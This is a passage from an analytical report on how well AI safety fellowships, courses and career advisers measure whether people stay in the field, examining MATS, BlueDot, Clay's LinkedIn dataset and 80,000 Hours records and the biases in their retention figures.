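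Eleven of the 18 (61 percent) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22 percent) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17 percent) were unemployed. MATS presents those three as the only ones not working on AI safety. But it also reports that one person (6 percent) was building skills in industry outside AI safety, and that one person, possibly the same one, had joined a leading AI company in a technical role unrelated to safety. Since the three groups account for all 18, anyone in that position must have been counted as doing some safety-related work, unless MATS learned of the case from outside the 18. The middle group may therefore include people who would count as leavers under a stricter definition.

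The unemployed group has the opposite problem, since it may include people who are still in the field. MATS defines employment as any paid position in a company, university or programme. A scholar who spent the autumn doing unpaid safety research while applying for jobs would therefore count as unemployed without having left the field. Some of the three may have found safety posts in January, and others may have given up and taken ordinary software jobs.

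Six of the 18 (33 percent) were independent researchers, a slightly higher share than in the earlier alumni survey, and four were doing PhDs. These two groups are likely to look different in a later follow-up. A PhD takes years, so a student will probably still be enrolled a year later, though possibly working on another subject. Independent researchers depend on grants, and if they leave when a grant runs out, no employer records the departure.

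MATS followed up only people who had entered the extension, so it has no comparable figures for the other 27 members of the cohort, 13 of whom never applied and 14 of whom were not accepted. Because selection favoured scholars with strong plans and funding already secured, the 27 were probably less likely than extension participants to be working in AI safety at the end of the year, though this may not be true of those who skipped the extension because they had a job or doctoral programme to go to.

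The following table applies the same bounds to each possible denominator. The last row treats all 45 scholars with no recorded outcome as unknown.

| Group | In the field, among those who replied | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First four cohorts (about 157) | 56 of 72 (78%) | 36% | 90% |
| Extension phase, full-time safety work (36) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 31% | 81% |
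| Extension phase, any safety work (36) | 15 of 18 (83%) | 42% | 92% |
| Whole fifth cohort, any safety work (63) | 15 of 18 (83%) | 24% | 95% |

By the same method, unemployment among the 36 could have been anywhere from 8 to 58 percent. Even if the 18 were a random sample of the scholars an extension like this might produce, three unemployed scholars among them would be compatible with a long-run unemployment rate of 4 to 41 percent. The 17 percent figure has been repeated more widely than it should have been because it is one of the few published numbers on what happens to fellows who don't find a post. It shows that some fellows chosen for their promise still had no paid work five months later, but not how common this is.

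Reply rates in this cohort also show how quickly contact fades. MATS's review of the main programme reported that 56 of the 63 scholars (89 percent) filled in the final survey. At the end of the extension, only 16 of 36 (44 percent) did, and the later follow-up reached 50 percent with the help of interviews. Fellowships have the best chance of arranging future contact while people are still taking part.

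### BlueDot's before-and-after count

BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses on AI safety. For its 2022 alignment course, the organizers received 450 applications and made 342 offers. They later judged from the applications, which included CVs and career plans, that 18 of the 342 (5 percent) were already working on AI safety when accepted. At the start of 2024 they surveyed alumni and searched LinkedIn pages, personal websites and blog posts for signs of safety work. They concluded that 123 people were then working roughly full-time on AI safety, which they report as 37 percent (123 divided by 342 is 36 percent).

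The rise from 18 to 123 mainly measures entry into the field, since most of the 342 had never worked in it and so could not leave it. It compares the number of people in the field on two dates, which depends on both arrivals and departures. It is therefore not a retention rate, though it is sometimes quoted alongside fellowship figures as if 37 percent of the group had stayed and 63 percent had left.

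We can't work out retention from the totals of 18 and 123 alone. If none of the 18 left and 105 others joined, the total would be 123 and retention would be 100 percent. The total would also be 123 if 160 others joined and 55 of the 178 who had worked in the field at some point had left by 2024, but retention would then be 69 percent.

The course had one small group whose retention could be measured, the 18 people who were already in the field in 2022. The published totals don't show what share of them were still there about two years later, because the totals combine this group with the other participants. The organizers describe the increase of 105 as people whom the course helped into the field, which assumes that all 18 stayed. If three had left, there would have been 108 new entrants.

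The denominator is also uncertain because it counts offers, and some people who received one may never have attended. The organizers had no reliable attendance records in 2022 because session leaders often failed to report who came. The numerator could be too high or too low. An online search will miss people who don't advertise their work, and it may include people who wrote a blog post about AI safety while doing something else.

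In their applications, 20 of the 105 had expressed no interest in a career in AI safety, and the organizers believe that most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already had tentative plans to enter. This difference helps in judging what the course achieved, but it doesn't show how long either group will stay. The 20 may be the more interesting group for a later study, because they come closest to being people whom a short course persuaded to change direction. It is not yet known whether they leave sooner than people who arrived with a plan.

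Comparing the 37 percent with MATS's 78 percent would be misleading for similar reasons. The course made offers to 76 percent of its applicants in 2022, while MATS accepted 15 percent of 429 applicants for its fifth cohort. MATS also recruits people who are already on their way into the field. When MATS asked the fifth cohort what they would have done without the programme, 24 percent said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13 percent said alignment research with one. MATS said its ideal applicant would already know as much about AI safety as someone who had completed the alignment course. The two figures can't be added together, because the same person could take the course in 2022, join MATS in 2024 and be counted as a success by both.

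### Plans and outcomes

Surveys can also record people's intentions years before their career outcomes are known. At the end of the extension phase, MATS asked scholars about their next steps. Sixteen replied, most of them based at its London office, although 45 percent of the cohort worked remotely. Nearly all wanted to join an existing organization, which about 43 percent listed as their first choice and 56 percent as their second. Roughly half rated their certainty about their plans at 7 or higher out of 10. No more than 30 percent of the responses mentioned alternatives such as working on another cause or "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate).

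The follow-up five months later found few exact matches between plans and outcomes, although most of the group had seemed likely, from these answers alone, to join established safety teams. One scholar had co-founded an organization as planned, two had entered or continued a PhD that was their first choice, and one had joined a safety organization and credited MATS for the job. Several had tried to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. At least one person who had aimed for such a company was unemployed.

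The mentors' predictions were also more hopeful than the outcomes. Midway through the main programme, MATS asked mentors what each scholar could achieve within a year if they wanted to. The mentors thought 23 of the 56 scholars assessed (41 percent) could probably get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. The follow-up covered only 18 people from that group, and the year wasn't over, so it is an imperfect test of the mentors' judgement. But together with the scholars' own plans, it suggests that mentors and scholars both overestimated how many suitable jobs newcomers could get. MATS attributes the unemployment it found partly to there being fewer safety positions than interested researchers.

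People can leave the field without meaning to, and a survey of whether newcomers intend to stay would miss these exits. Among people with secure jobs, intentions might instead overstate turnover, with many thinking about leaving but few doing so.

### Thinking about leaving

The best-known figures of this kind come from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg, founder of Clearer Thinking, which makes psychological tools and runs surveys. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him about it for 80,000 Hours, describes the sample as about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. According to the interview summary, *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, 52 percent said that psychological challenges made them at least moderately less effective, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving.

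Clearer Thinking's survey invitation asked for people working on a long list of problems, including climate change and global health, and the summary gives no separate figure for AI safety. The invitation also described the subject as the psychological challenges of such work, so people who had struggled were presumably more likely to volunteer. Partly for these reasons, the survey can't show that nearly half of the AI safety workforce is about to leave.

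The survey invitation also welcomed people who no longer did this kind of work, and they would almost certainly have said they had considered leaving. If 10 of 80 respondents were former workers who all answered yes, they would account for 10 of the 36 yes answers (45 percent of 80). The other 26 would come from the 70 people still working, so 37 percent of current workers would have answered yes. The actual number of former workers could be smaller, or zero.

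The number of answers is also uncertain. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Greenberg says that between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. With 80 answers, random variation gives a range of about 34 to 56 percent. That range leaves out the effect of who chose to take part, which is larger and can't be measured.

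The wording matters most, because "cutting back" might mean going from sixty hours a week to forty, which would not count as leaving by any definition and might help someone stay. The summary also gives no time period, so someone who briefly considered leaving three years ago may be counted the same as someone now drafting a resignation letter. A person who has worked in the field for a decade has had far more occasions to consider leaving than one who joined last spring.

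Figures this high are common in research careers with little job security. In *Nature*'s international survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51 percent had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The samples and questions differ, so the six-point gap means little. Still, one might have guessed roughly 45 percent for overworked researchers on short contracts, without considering anything specific to AI risk.

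### From intention to quitting

In a model that the organizational psychologist William Mobley published in 1977, a dissatisfied employee first thinks about quitting, then looks at alternatives, compares them with the present job, forms an intention to quit, and finally quits. People can stop at any stage or return to an earlier one. Considering leaving is an early stage, while most research on "turnover intentions" measures a later one, such as whether someone plans to leave within the next year.

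Intentions at that later stage predict quitting, though only moderately. Robert Steel and Nestor Ovalle pooled earlier studies in 1984 and found an average correlation of 0.50 between intending to leave and leaving, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a larger meta-analysis in 2000, Rodger Griffeth, Peter Hom and Stefan Gaertner found a correlation of 0.38. Intentions were still among the best predictors, ahead of job satisfaction and pay.

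Suppose 45 of 100 workers have considered leaving their jobs, and over the next year 12 of those 45 leave, along with 3 of the other 55. The correlation between having considered leaving and actually leaving is then about 0.3. Those who had considered it are about five times as likely to leave (27 percent against 5 percent), which helps an employer decide whom to talk to. But 33 of the 45 stay, and a forecast of 45 departures would be three times the actual 15.

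Now suppose that only 5 of the 100 leave, which is about the annual rate for the most engaged effective altruists. Even if all 5 had considered leaving, 40 of the 45 who considered it would stay. The correlation would be at most 0.25, because far more people consider leaving than leave. Correlations like those in the meta-analyses would require either more departures or a narrower question that fewer people answer yes to.

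The number of people who leave also depends on the time period. At 5 percent a year, 23 of the 100 would be gone after five years. If all 23 were among the 45 who had considered leaving, about half of that group would have left. So the 45 percent is compatible with strong retention over one year and substantial losses over five, but we can't use it to predict either.

A correlation across individuals also doesn't show whether groups with more people thinking of leaving lose more staff. In a 2016 study of US federal agencies, Galia Cohen, Robert Blake and Doug Goodman compared the share of staff who said they intended to leave with the share who did. They concluded that the two had different predictors and that intended turnover was a poor substitute for actual turnover. Federal employment is unusually stable, so the gap may be narrower in AI safety, where contracts are shorter and many researchers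 could move to well-paid technical jobs. Even so, the 45 percent figure could be used to forecast turnover in the field only if intentions predicted departures at the group level.

Most of this research is about people leaving an employer rather than a field. Leaving a field usually means giving up more, including colleagues and specialist knowledge, so I expect that people who consider it follow through less often than people who consider leaving a job. Nobody seems to have tested this among AI safety workers.

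The 45 percent is better used as a baseline. If a comparable group were asked the same question each year and the share rose from 45 to 60 percent, that would be a reason to expect more departures, even without knowing how many. Directly testing whether a yes answer predicts departure would require tracking the people who gave it, which is impossible here because the replies were fully anonymous.

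## Tracing fellowship alumni through public profiles

Profile tracing means checking alumni's LinkedIn pages, personal websites and employers' staff lists to judge who still works on AI safety. A programme can do this without contacting its alumni, because most people looking for research jobs keep a LinkedIn page or a personal website. The best-known retention figure in the field, MATS's claim that 80 percent of its alumni work on AI safety or security, probably rests at least partly on profile tracing. So does a dataset of 647 people from nine fellowships, which also shows how many went from one fellowship to another.

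### How profile tracing works

The researcher starts with a list of everyone who took part, ideally with the date each person finished, then finds each person's current role and checks whether it meets a definition of AI safety work. Finally, the researcher decides how to count people whose profiles are missing, out of date or too vague to judge.

The last two decisions can greatly change the result. If 120 of a programme's 200 alumni clearly work on AI safety, 30 clearly don't and 50 are ambiguous or missing, retention is 60 percent when the 50 count as having left, 80 percent when they are excluded and 85 percent when they count as having stayed. CEA's staff faced the same choice over unclear cases when they counted engaged members.

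Tracing alumni through public profiles has a major advantage over surveying them, because it doesn't depend on their replies. Someone who would ignore a questionnaire from a programme they attended three years ago may still keep their LinkedIn page up to date for recruiters. When Ben West looked up 39 staff of effective altruist organizations by hand, he found at least some information on all but one. Fellows are harder to trace than salaried staff, though, because many go on to independent research, which no employer lists.

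Outdated profiles also probably overstate retention more often than they understate it. People tend to edit their page when they start a job, so a researcher who quits a safety team in March and joins a bank in September may seem to work on safety all summer. If 12 of every 100 people leave the field each year and take six months to update their pages, about 6 recent leavers will still look like safety workers at any time. Late updates also hide people who have just found their first safety job, which matters most in the months after a fellowship ends.

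Staff lists can also mislead, because the same person may appear on several. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes an attempt in spring 2026 to map the whole field for MATS, which relied almost entirely on public information. A related post, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*, describes finding the same man in a senior position at four organizations. He turned out to be a longstanding funder of safety organizations, and he was not the only such case. A count of names on staff pages would have included him four times, and someone tracing his career would have had to guess which job, if any, was his main one.

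Job titles often don't reveal what people do. A "member of technical staff" at an AI company could be testing models for dangerous behaviour or making them more powerful. Alumni can be hard to classify even from their own descriptions of their work. *MATS alumni impact analysis* quotes one who was a postdoctoral researcher on topics other than alignment and thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had gone back to a PhD at Imperial College and was trying to build it around an idea from the programme. On LinkedIn both would probably look like ordinary academics, but only the second was clearly still in the field. One of three alumni who chose "capabilities" as their category said the job included alignment as well as pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model).

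The effect of misclassification can be calculated if we know how often it happens. Let *p* be the true share of alumni in the field, *s* the share of safety workers whom the researcher classifies correctly, and *f* the share of everyone else whom the researcher mistakes for safety workers. The reported share *r* is then

*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, which rearranges to *p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

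If a researcher reports that 80 percent of alumni work in safety and has correctly classified 95 percent of those who do (*s*), the true share depends on how many of the other alumni were mistaken for safety workers (*f*). It is 82 percent if a tenth were, 77 percent if three-tenths were and 67 percent if half were. Even a careful researcher could misjudge half, because people who leave safety research often take jobs at AI companies or universities, where they are easily mistaken for safety researchers. The only way to learn *s* and *f* is to ask a sample of alumni what they do and compare their answers with the researcher's guesses.

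### MATS's 80 percent

In the second half of 2025, while advertising its ninth programme, MATS announced that 80 percent of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. This is a better measure of retention than a figure for all alumni because it excludes the most recent graduates. Everyone counted had finished the programme at least about eight months earlier, and some had finished more than three years earlier.

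The announcement gives a percentage without the numerator or denominator, but cohort sizes give a rough denominator. The first four cohorts had about 157 alumni, the fifth had 63, and the summer 2024 programme had about 90, according to MATS's co-founder and chief executive, Ryan Kidd, in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*. That makes about 310 people, slightly fewer if anyone attended twice, and 80 percent of them is about 250. But MATS may have excluded people it couldn't trace, in which case both numbers would be smaller.

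In a comment on the 2024 alumni survey, Kidd wrote that MATS was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. He said MATS would share the results, but it doesn't appear to have published a list of outcomes or a rule for deciding what counts as safety or security work. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the 80 percent includes doctoral students, people on grants or security engineers with no particular interest in AI.

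The 80 percent figure may not come from the tracing, since the 2024 survey found 78 percent of respondents in the field, which rounds to 80. If MATS traced nearly all of the 310 and found 80 percent still in the field, the alumni who ignored the survey must have stayed about as often as those who answered it, and retention is at the top of the range that was plausible from the survey. If the figure was carried over from the survey, it adds no information about the alumni who didn't respond.

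In an undated forum thread, someone writing for MATS said that longitudinal career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. If 80 percent of alumni work on safety, then about 10 percent work on capabilities. In the survey, only 1.4 percent chose that category, or 4.1 percent with two late replies that Kidd thought it misleading to include. Either the survey missed many of the alumni who had gone to work on capabilities, or whoever classified the careers was stricter about what counts as safety work than the alumni were. In the second case, the 80 percent would be more credible.

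A few months later, advertising its summer 2026 programme, MATS wrote that about 80 percent of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security", without the earlier qualifier "before 2025". The number of papers had risen from over 115 to over 150 and citations from over 5,200 to over 7,400, but the number of people trained had changed only from "450+" to 446. The share working in the field and the share who had founded start-ups, about 10 percent, were both the same as before. A fresh count could have produced the same round numbers, but it seems more likely that MATS kept the old estimate and dropped its condition.

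If 80 percent of all 446 people worked in the field, that would be about 357 people, over a hundred more than the original claim. Many of the extra people would still have been at MATS. Of the 98 researchers in the last programme before the first announcement, 75 were continuing into a six-month extension. Counting them as working in AI safety would put that cohort at 77 percent before anyone had found a job elsewhere. The missing qualifier will matter more as MATS moves to three fellowships a year (MATS, 2026), because a larger share of its alumni will be recent at any time.

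Kidd has said he would prefer an independent analysis by a capable team to one done by a programme or its funders. He was discussing how much good such programmes do, and thought an outside team would need expertise in AI safety strategy that is difficult to hire. Finding out where 310 people work requires much less of that expertise, although whoever sorts them would have to know the field well enough to recognize a safety team.

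### Clay's dataset of nine fellowships

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, is the largest public attempt at profile tracing. It covers 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former participants in nine fellowships that Clay considered advanced enough to lead straight to a job. Most of these fellowships train technical or governance researchers, but Talos Network and Tarbell focus on placing people in policy and journalism.

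| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

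Clay estimated that around 80 percent of the alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He warned that this was only a rough indication, because he had produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract data and his own judgement to decide who counted. When a reader surprised by the high figure asked for his definition, he said he had no formal one and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He pointed out that MATS reported a similar share, but agreed it would be surprising if alumni of the other programmes stayed in the field at as high a rate.

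The agreement between Clay's figure and the MATS figure is weak support for either. A third of Clay's profiles belong to MATS alumni, so the two groups overlap, and neither source defines what it counted as AI safety work. If both researchers counted borderline jobs as AI safety, their figures would agree and both be too high.

Clay also estimated that 4.5 percent, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models) but were not explicitly on safety teams. It isn't clear whether he counted them among the 80 percent. If he did, excluding them would lower the share to about 75 percent. Some of the 30 may do safety work under a general job title, so the correct reduction is probably smaller.

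The more serious problem is that Clay worked from LinkedIn pages that mention a fellowship, not from a list of participants such as a programme would have. He therefore missed anyone who never added the fellowship to their page or who deleted it. He found 218 people from MATS, which has had about 446, so he seems to have covered roughly half. If 80 percent of that half were in the field, the share for all MATS alumni could be anywhere from 39 to 90 percent. Although searching LinkedIn doesn't depend on people replying, these bounds are almost the same as those for the survey that half of the alumni didn't answer.

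Alumni who don't list their fellowship on their profiles probably leave the field more often than the rest, so tracing alumni this way would overestimate retention. A researcher applying to safety organizations has good reason to list a fellowship, while someone who now works in insurance may see no point in mentioning ten weeks of alignment research. The bias would be smaller for MATS than for less famous programmes, because a MATS fellowship looks good on an application to almost any technology company.

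Including current participants also raises the result, because someone in the middle of a fellowship automatically counts as working on AI safety. The effect is probably modest. If 60 of the 647 were current fellows, for example, removing them would lower the figure from 80 percent to 78.

### Who does a second fellowship

The figures on repeat fellowships are more reliable than the 80 percent figure because checking whether a page lists a second fellowship takes less judgement. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5 percent) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one afterwards, so 13 had done both and attended at least three.

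These figures are probably underestimates. Clay notes that people are much less likely to list less competitive programmes, so the true share who had done an earlier fellowship may be well above 12.4 percent. That weakens his inference that most fellows come from outside the usual sequence of programmes. Including current participants, who can't have done a later fellowship yet, also lowers the 11.1 percent.

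The clearest difference is between ERA and MATS. Among ERA fellows, 20.2 percent (17 people) went on to another fellowship, twice as many as had done one before. Among MATS fellows, 6.9 percent (15 people) did, about half as many as had done one before. The gap between the two programmes is too large to plausibly be due to chance, even with so few people. Clay concluded that ERA may be an earlier-stage programme than its reputation suggests and that it feeds other fellowships. He attributed the MATS pattern to its prestige.

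The MATS extension could also explain part of the difference. About three-quarters of MATS fellows now stay for another 6 to 12 months with funding. They don't need to look for a second fellowship, and on LinkedIn the extra months usually look like part of the first. An ERA fellow who wanted as much additional training might have to apply elsewhere, and Clay would count that as a repeat. A MATS fellow could therefore spend a year in temporary training and appear in the table as having done one fellowship.

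The figures for the smallest programmes are less reliable. Clay found nine links between GovAI and IAPS, two governance organizations, but his table shows only four IAPS fellows with any other fellowship. He presumably counted most people who attended both under GovAI only.

### Circulation or transition

Clay thought it inefficient that over a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion about mental health in AI safety, a participant took the point much further, comparing the field with early-career academia, where many researchers move from one short contract to the next.

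The participant argued that if 80 percent of alumni remain in the field, many of them must be moving between temporary posts without finding stable ones. The field expects more than 2,000 fellowship places in 2026, many lasting only a few months, and one in five of Clay's fellows had done more than one fellowship. By the participant's account, 63 percent of earlier MATS scholars applied for independent research funding straight after the programme, and the extension has since taken over much of that role. The participant also cited MATS's small follow-up after its extension, which found some scholars doing independent research and others unemployed. Employers interviewed by MATS said they hired only people who could work with almost no supervision. Postdoctoral researchers also lack job security, but their contracts usually last years, while a fellow may have to apply again after three months.

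One reader of Clay's post had already offered a more ordinary explanation, that a fellowship can be seen as funding and mentorship for a career change. Some people need about three months of support, others need six and so do two fellowships, and some change careers later or never. Another commenter, who had applied to several of these programmes, had found MATS and GovAI more senior than ERA, Pivotal and Talos. Someone who goes from ERA to GovAI may be moving up. ERA and GovAI had 13 links in Clay's data, as many as any other pair, but his list doesn't show which fellowship came first.

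The figures on repeat fellowships don't give the circulation argument enough support. If 80 percent of the 647 people work in AI safety, that is about 518. Even if all 72 who did a later fellowship were among them and still in that fellowship, they would make up only 14 percent of the 518. Most of the circulation, if it exists, must happen through grants, extensions, doctorates and fixed-term contracts, which Clay's table doesn't cover. The figures for MATS scholars are better evidence that temporary work is common soon after a fellowship, but they don't show that it is still common three years later.

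Someone on a second fellowship counts as retained under either account, but the two accounts lead to different predictions about the future. Consider two hypothetical programmes that each have 80 of 100 alumni in the field today, so that both could truthfully advertise 80 percent retention. In the first, all 80 have permanent jobs, and 5 percent leave each year. In the second, 40 have permanent jobs with the same exit rate, and the other 40 hold six-month posts, with an 85 percent chance of finding another each time one ends. After two years, the first programme would have 72 alumni still in the field and the second would have 57.

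### What dated job histories would add

Clay looked at each person's fellowships in order but judged whether they were in the field at a single moment. That can't distinguish the two accounts, because they look identical during a second fellowship. One person might do fellowships in early and mid-2024 and join a nonprofit in September, where she still works. Another might do the same two fellowships, live on a grant for six months and then start a third. Someone checking in July 2024 would find both on their second fellowship and record them as retained. If they checked again in 2026, they would find both still in AI safety and, without the dates, would still miss most of the difference.

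LinkedIn entries usually show the month in which each job started and ended. A researcher could use these dates to work out what each person was doing 6, 12, 24 and 36 months after their first fellowship, including at each point only people who had finished at least that long before. Clay lists the share still in AI safety after one, two and three years as an open question his dataset could answer, and he thinks the steps are quite straightforward. He shares the raw data case by case because it contains personal information.

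Dated histories would also test the circulation argument directly. If second fellowships are mostly part of a normal transition, the share of people in temporary posts should fall steadily over time as most of them move into longer jobs. If people are circulating, that share should stay high, or fall mainly because people leave the field. Gaps between entries would show how often fellows go without work, except where people hide gaps by stretching the dates of the jobs on either side.

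LinkedIn profiles rarely show whether a research job is permanent or ends when a grant runs out. An analyst would have to judge job security by how long someone has held the job, and a job that began six months ago could be either kind. Someone who leaves for an ordinary software company might also delete the whole period from their profile, and would then be missed by any search for the fellowship's name. A programme could avoid this by tracing everyone on its own attendance list, including people whose profiles no longer mention it.

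## Career tracking by advising organizations and funders

Career advisers and funders often meet people before they enter AI safety, so they could in principle track them from the first conversation. 80,000 Hours has published reviews of its records since 2014. The reviews cover thousands of people who changed their career plans but contain only three figures on people who later gave up. The organization knew of no drop-outs in 2015, had downgraded nine of about 133 larger career changes by the end of 2018, and found no drop-outs among 27 of its most successful cases in 2020. None of these figures is a retention rate for AI safety, because the groups include people in other fields and staff were not judging whether each person still did safety work.

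### What counted as a plan change

80,000 Hours' first evaluation, *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014), counted a "significant plan change" when someone reported changing their estimated chance of pursuing some mission, cause or next step by at least 20 percentage points. The person also had to credit 80,000 Hours, and there had to be a plausible explanation of how its advice had caused the change. A reader who went from 55 to 75 percent likely to choose medical school could qualify without having acted on the new plan.

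By December 2013 the staff had found 107 such people, 58 through a survey, 20 through an evaluation of the organization's coaching, 19 through a blog post and 10 from their own knowledge. Few of the plans concerned AI. Thirty-nine of the 107 planned to take well-paid jobs so they could donate, and in a random sample of 20, only 3 had become more likely to work on reducing existential risk.

By 2015, 80,000 Hours had become a little stricter about which plan changes it counted. *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015) reports that 85 of 218 survey respondents said they had significantly changed their plans because of the organization. Staff removed 13 whom they had already counted and 18 others, most of whom had given vague answers or only intended to shift later, which left 54. But the definition still concerned intentions. *Update on number of significant plan changes*, which put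 the total at 453 by the end of 2015, counted people who had changed the career path they "intend to pursue".

80,000 Hours then began rating changes by their expected impact. Its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) reported about 3,200 plan changes since 2013, of which only 107 were rated 10 or higher, which usually meant that the person had entered a path the organization recommended. (The 2013 total was also 107, by coincidence.) The other 97 percent were smaller changes, such as switching graduate programme, pledging to donate, or aiming to enter a recommended path within three years.

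80,000 Hours estimated that 30 percent of the people behind 2017's larger changes had not yet passed a major milestone, mostly because they were waiting for an offer from a graduate programme. Another 30 percent had passed one but were still training or building experience, and 40 percent had started to have an impact. More than 15 people were in graduate school with the aim of doing technical AI safety research. If one of them had given up during the degree, it would be debatable whether they had left the field or never entered it.

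After criticism of its methods in 2018, 80,000 Hours moved to two measures. Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, reported 11 net new "top plan changes", which staff identified through detailed case studies, and 188 "criteria-based plan changes". In the organization's 2022 user survey, people met the criteria if they had taken a different job or course of study and there was at least a 30 percent chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. Of the 1,021 respondents who said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, 266 met the criteria. Meeting them is better evidence of entry than a change of intention, but someone who took a job and then left it could still qualify.

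### Reversals and drop-out

The 2014 evaluation examined how long plan changes last. 80,000 Hours reported that most people seemed to have acted on their new plans by then, and that most of the rest had not had time to, often because they were still at university. The staff had found no evidence that many had abandoned their plans, and intended to keep tracking the 107 people.

80,000 Hours' *Review of program performance May 2015* (2015) reports that the total had reached 188 and that the organization still knew of no one who had dropped out and given up on a high-impact career. This is weak evidence because the main survey was voluntary. Only 13 of the original 107, the repeat cases that staff removed, are known to have answered it. Others may have replied without saying yes, and staff knew about a quarter of the group personally, but a good number of the remaining 94 could have given up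 without 80,000 Hours learning of it.

The best published figures on reversals come from the 80,000 Hours review of 2018 (80,000 Hours, 2019). The organization lowered a career plan change's rating if it learned that the person had not followed through. Its table of ratings lists 133 changes rated 10, along with 9 that it later downgraded. Dividing each year's downgrades by the number of earlier changes still rated 10 gives a rough annual rate of reversal.

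| Year | Rated 10 in earlier years | Downgraded during the year | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 29 | 2 | 7% |
| 2017 | 43 | 0 | 0% |
| 2018 | 93 | 7 | 8% |
| All three | 165 | 9 | 5% |

The last row adds up the yearly groups, so it counts some people two or three times. Five percent a year is close to the 4.4 percent implied by Todd's estimate for the 2,000 most engaged effective altruists, but the two figures do not necessarily confirm each other.

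These figures measure different things, though. Not following through on a plan is different from following through and leaving three years later. The review doesn't give reasons for the nine downgrades, and ratings also depended on how likely the change was to have happened without 80,000 Hours. Someone still working in AI safety could have their rating lowered if it emerged that they would have entered the field anyway. 80,000 Hours also thought it had probably applied a stricter standard for a rating of 10 in 2018, which might explain why seven of the nine downgrades came that year.

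The table also has no row for downgrades among the 1,986 people rated 1, who were probably the most likely to return to their old plans. It does include five negative ratings, but those were for people whose careers 80,000 Hours thought it had made worse.

Todd's 2020 review of drop-out in effective altruism included one sample from these records. It combined 16 top plan changes with about 11 others once rated 100 under the older system. He and his colleagues found no one who had left the community. The sample sensibly included anyone who had ever received one of these classifications, so a later downgrade would not have removed a person from it, as it would from a list of current successes.

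The average person in the sample had been on the list for only about two years, and Todd noted that people may be unlikely to drop out so soon after changing jobs. The sample is also small. If 4.4 percent of such people left each year, we would expect about two of the 27 to have left after two years, but there would be a 9 percent chance that none had. The result therefore hardly distinguishes Todd's general estimate from a much lower rate. As elsewhere in his review, a move from AI safety to another cause would not have counted as dropping out.

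Todd mentioned one more reversal later that year. The 11 net new top plan changes were 12 additions minus one case that staff removed because it no longer seemed to meet the criteria when they re-evaluated it. The summary doesn't explain what had changed.

### Biases in the records

In September 2017, 80,000 Hours received 225 applications for coaching, placed 43 people in the top tier and coached 41. It looked for applicants whom it could help and who had the best chance of entering its recommended paths. If the people it coached stayed in AI safety for a long time, we could therefore infer little about the 184 it did not coach, some of whom may have entered the field on their own.

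The staff expected about 4 of the 41 people coached to make a large plan change within six months and about 8 within eighteen months. These forecasts treat everyone coached as one cohort, as a retention study should, but they are about entering the field. The published figures stop once someone makes the change, so they don't show how long people stay.

The records also depend on how hard staff looked for career changes. Two monthly totals in 2017 were unusually high partly because staff had made an extra effort to assess their impact. In 2018 the number of new changes rated 1 fell by 145, which 80,000 Hours thought was mainly because it had tried less hard to track them. People who have given up are presumably harder to find than people who have just got a job, who have good news to share and may want to thank someone.

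Late discovery also biases the list. 80,000 Hours recorded a career change in the month it learned of it, and people reported a large change about two years, on average, after first visiting the website. That delay included both the time people took to change careers and the time staff took to find out. Anyone who entered and left AI safety before the staff heard about them would be missing from the list.

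Suppose 100 people enter the field in January 2015, 20 of them leave during the year, and an adviser first hears about the remaining 80 in January 2016. If 8 of those leave in 2016, the adviser's records show that 90 percent stayed for a year after being recorded. The true retention rate is 80 percent after one year and 72 percent after two. An adviser who contacted everyone on a fixed date after their first call would avoid this problem.

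80,000 Hours acknowledged in 2014 that many of the people it surveyed were supporters who might want to tell it what it hoped to hear. A staff member later made a similar point about the in-depth case studies, in which 80,000 Hours staff usually ask the questions themselves. The same person said that judgements of impact varied noticeably between raters, and even when one rater repeated them later, so a lower score doesn't always mean that someone's career has changed.

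Outsiders can't check most of 80,000 Hours' case studies. In a reply published in *80,000 Hours annual review released*, the organization explained that it kept them private because many of the details were sensitive. In its 2017 review, it offered detailed studies, with the permission of the people involved, to anyone considering a donation of more than $100,000. Advisers have good reason to withhold names and stories for privacy, but they could still publish how many people they had tried to contact, how many they had reached and how many were still in the field.

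In one published example, 80,000 Hours described a former lawyer who became a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, then advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and then joined a think tank focused on AI policy. The Centre and OpenAI would each have recorded a departure, but by following him from job to job, 80,000 Hours could see that he was still working on AI.

### What the missing retention rate would change

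Advisers need to know how long people stay because the value of a career change depends on it. In 2014, 80,000 Hours credited each plan change with 0.8 years of redirected work. It calculated this by multiplying its 20 percent threshold by four years, the average time between job changes according to a source it cited. It noted that the chance of drop-out became highly important for benefits further in the future.

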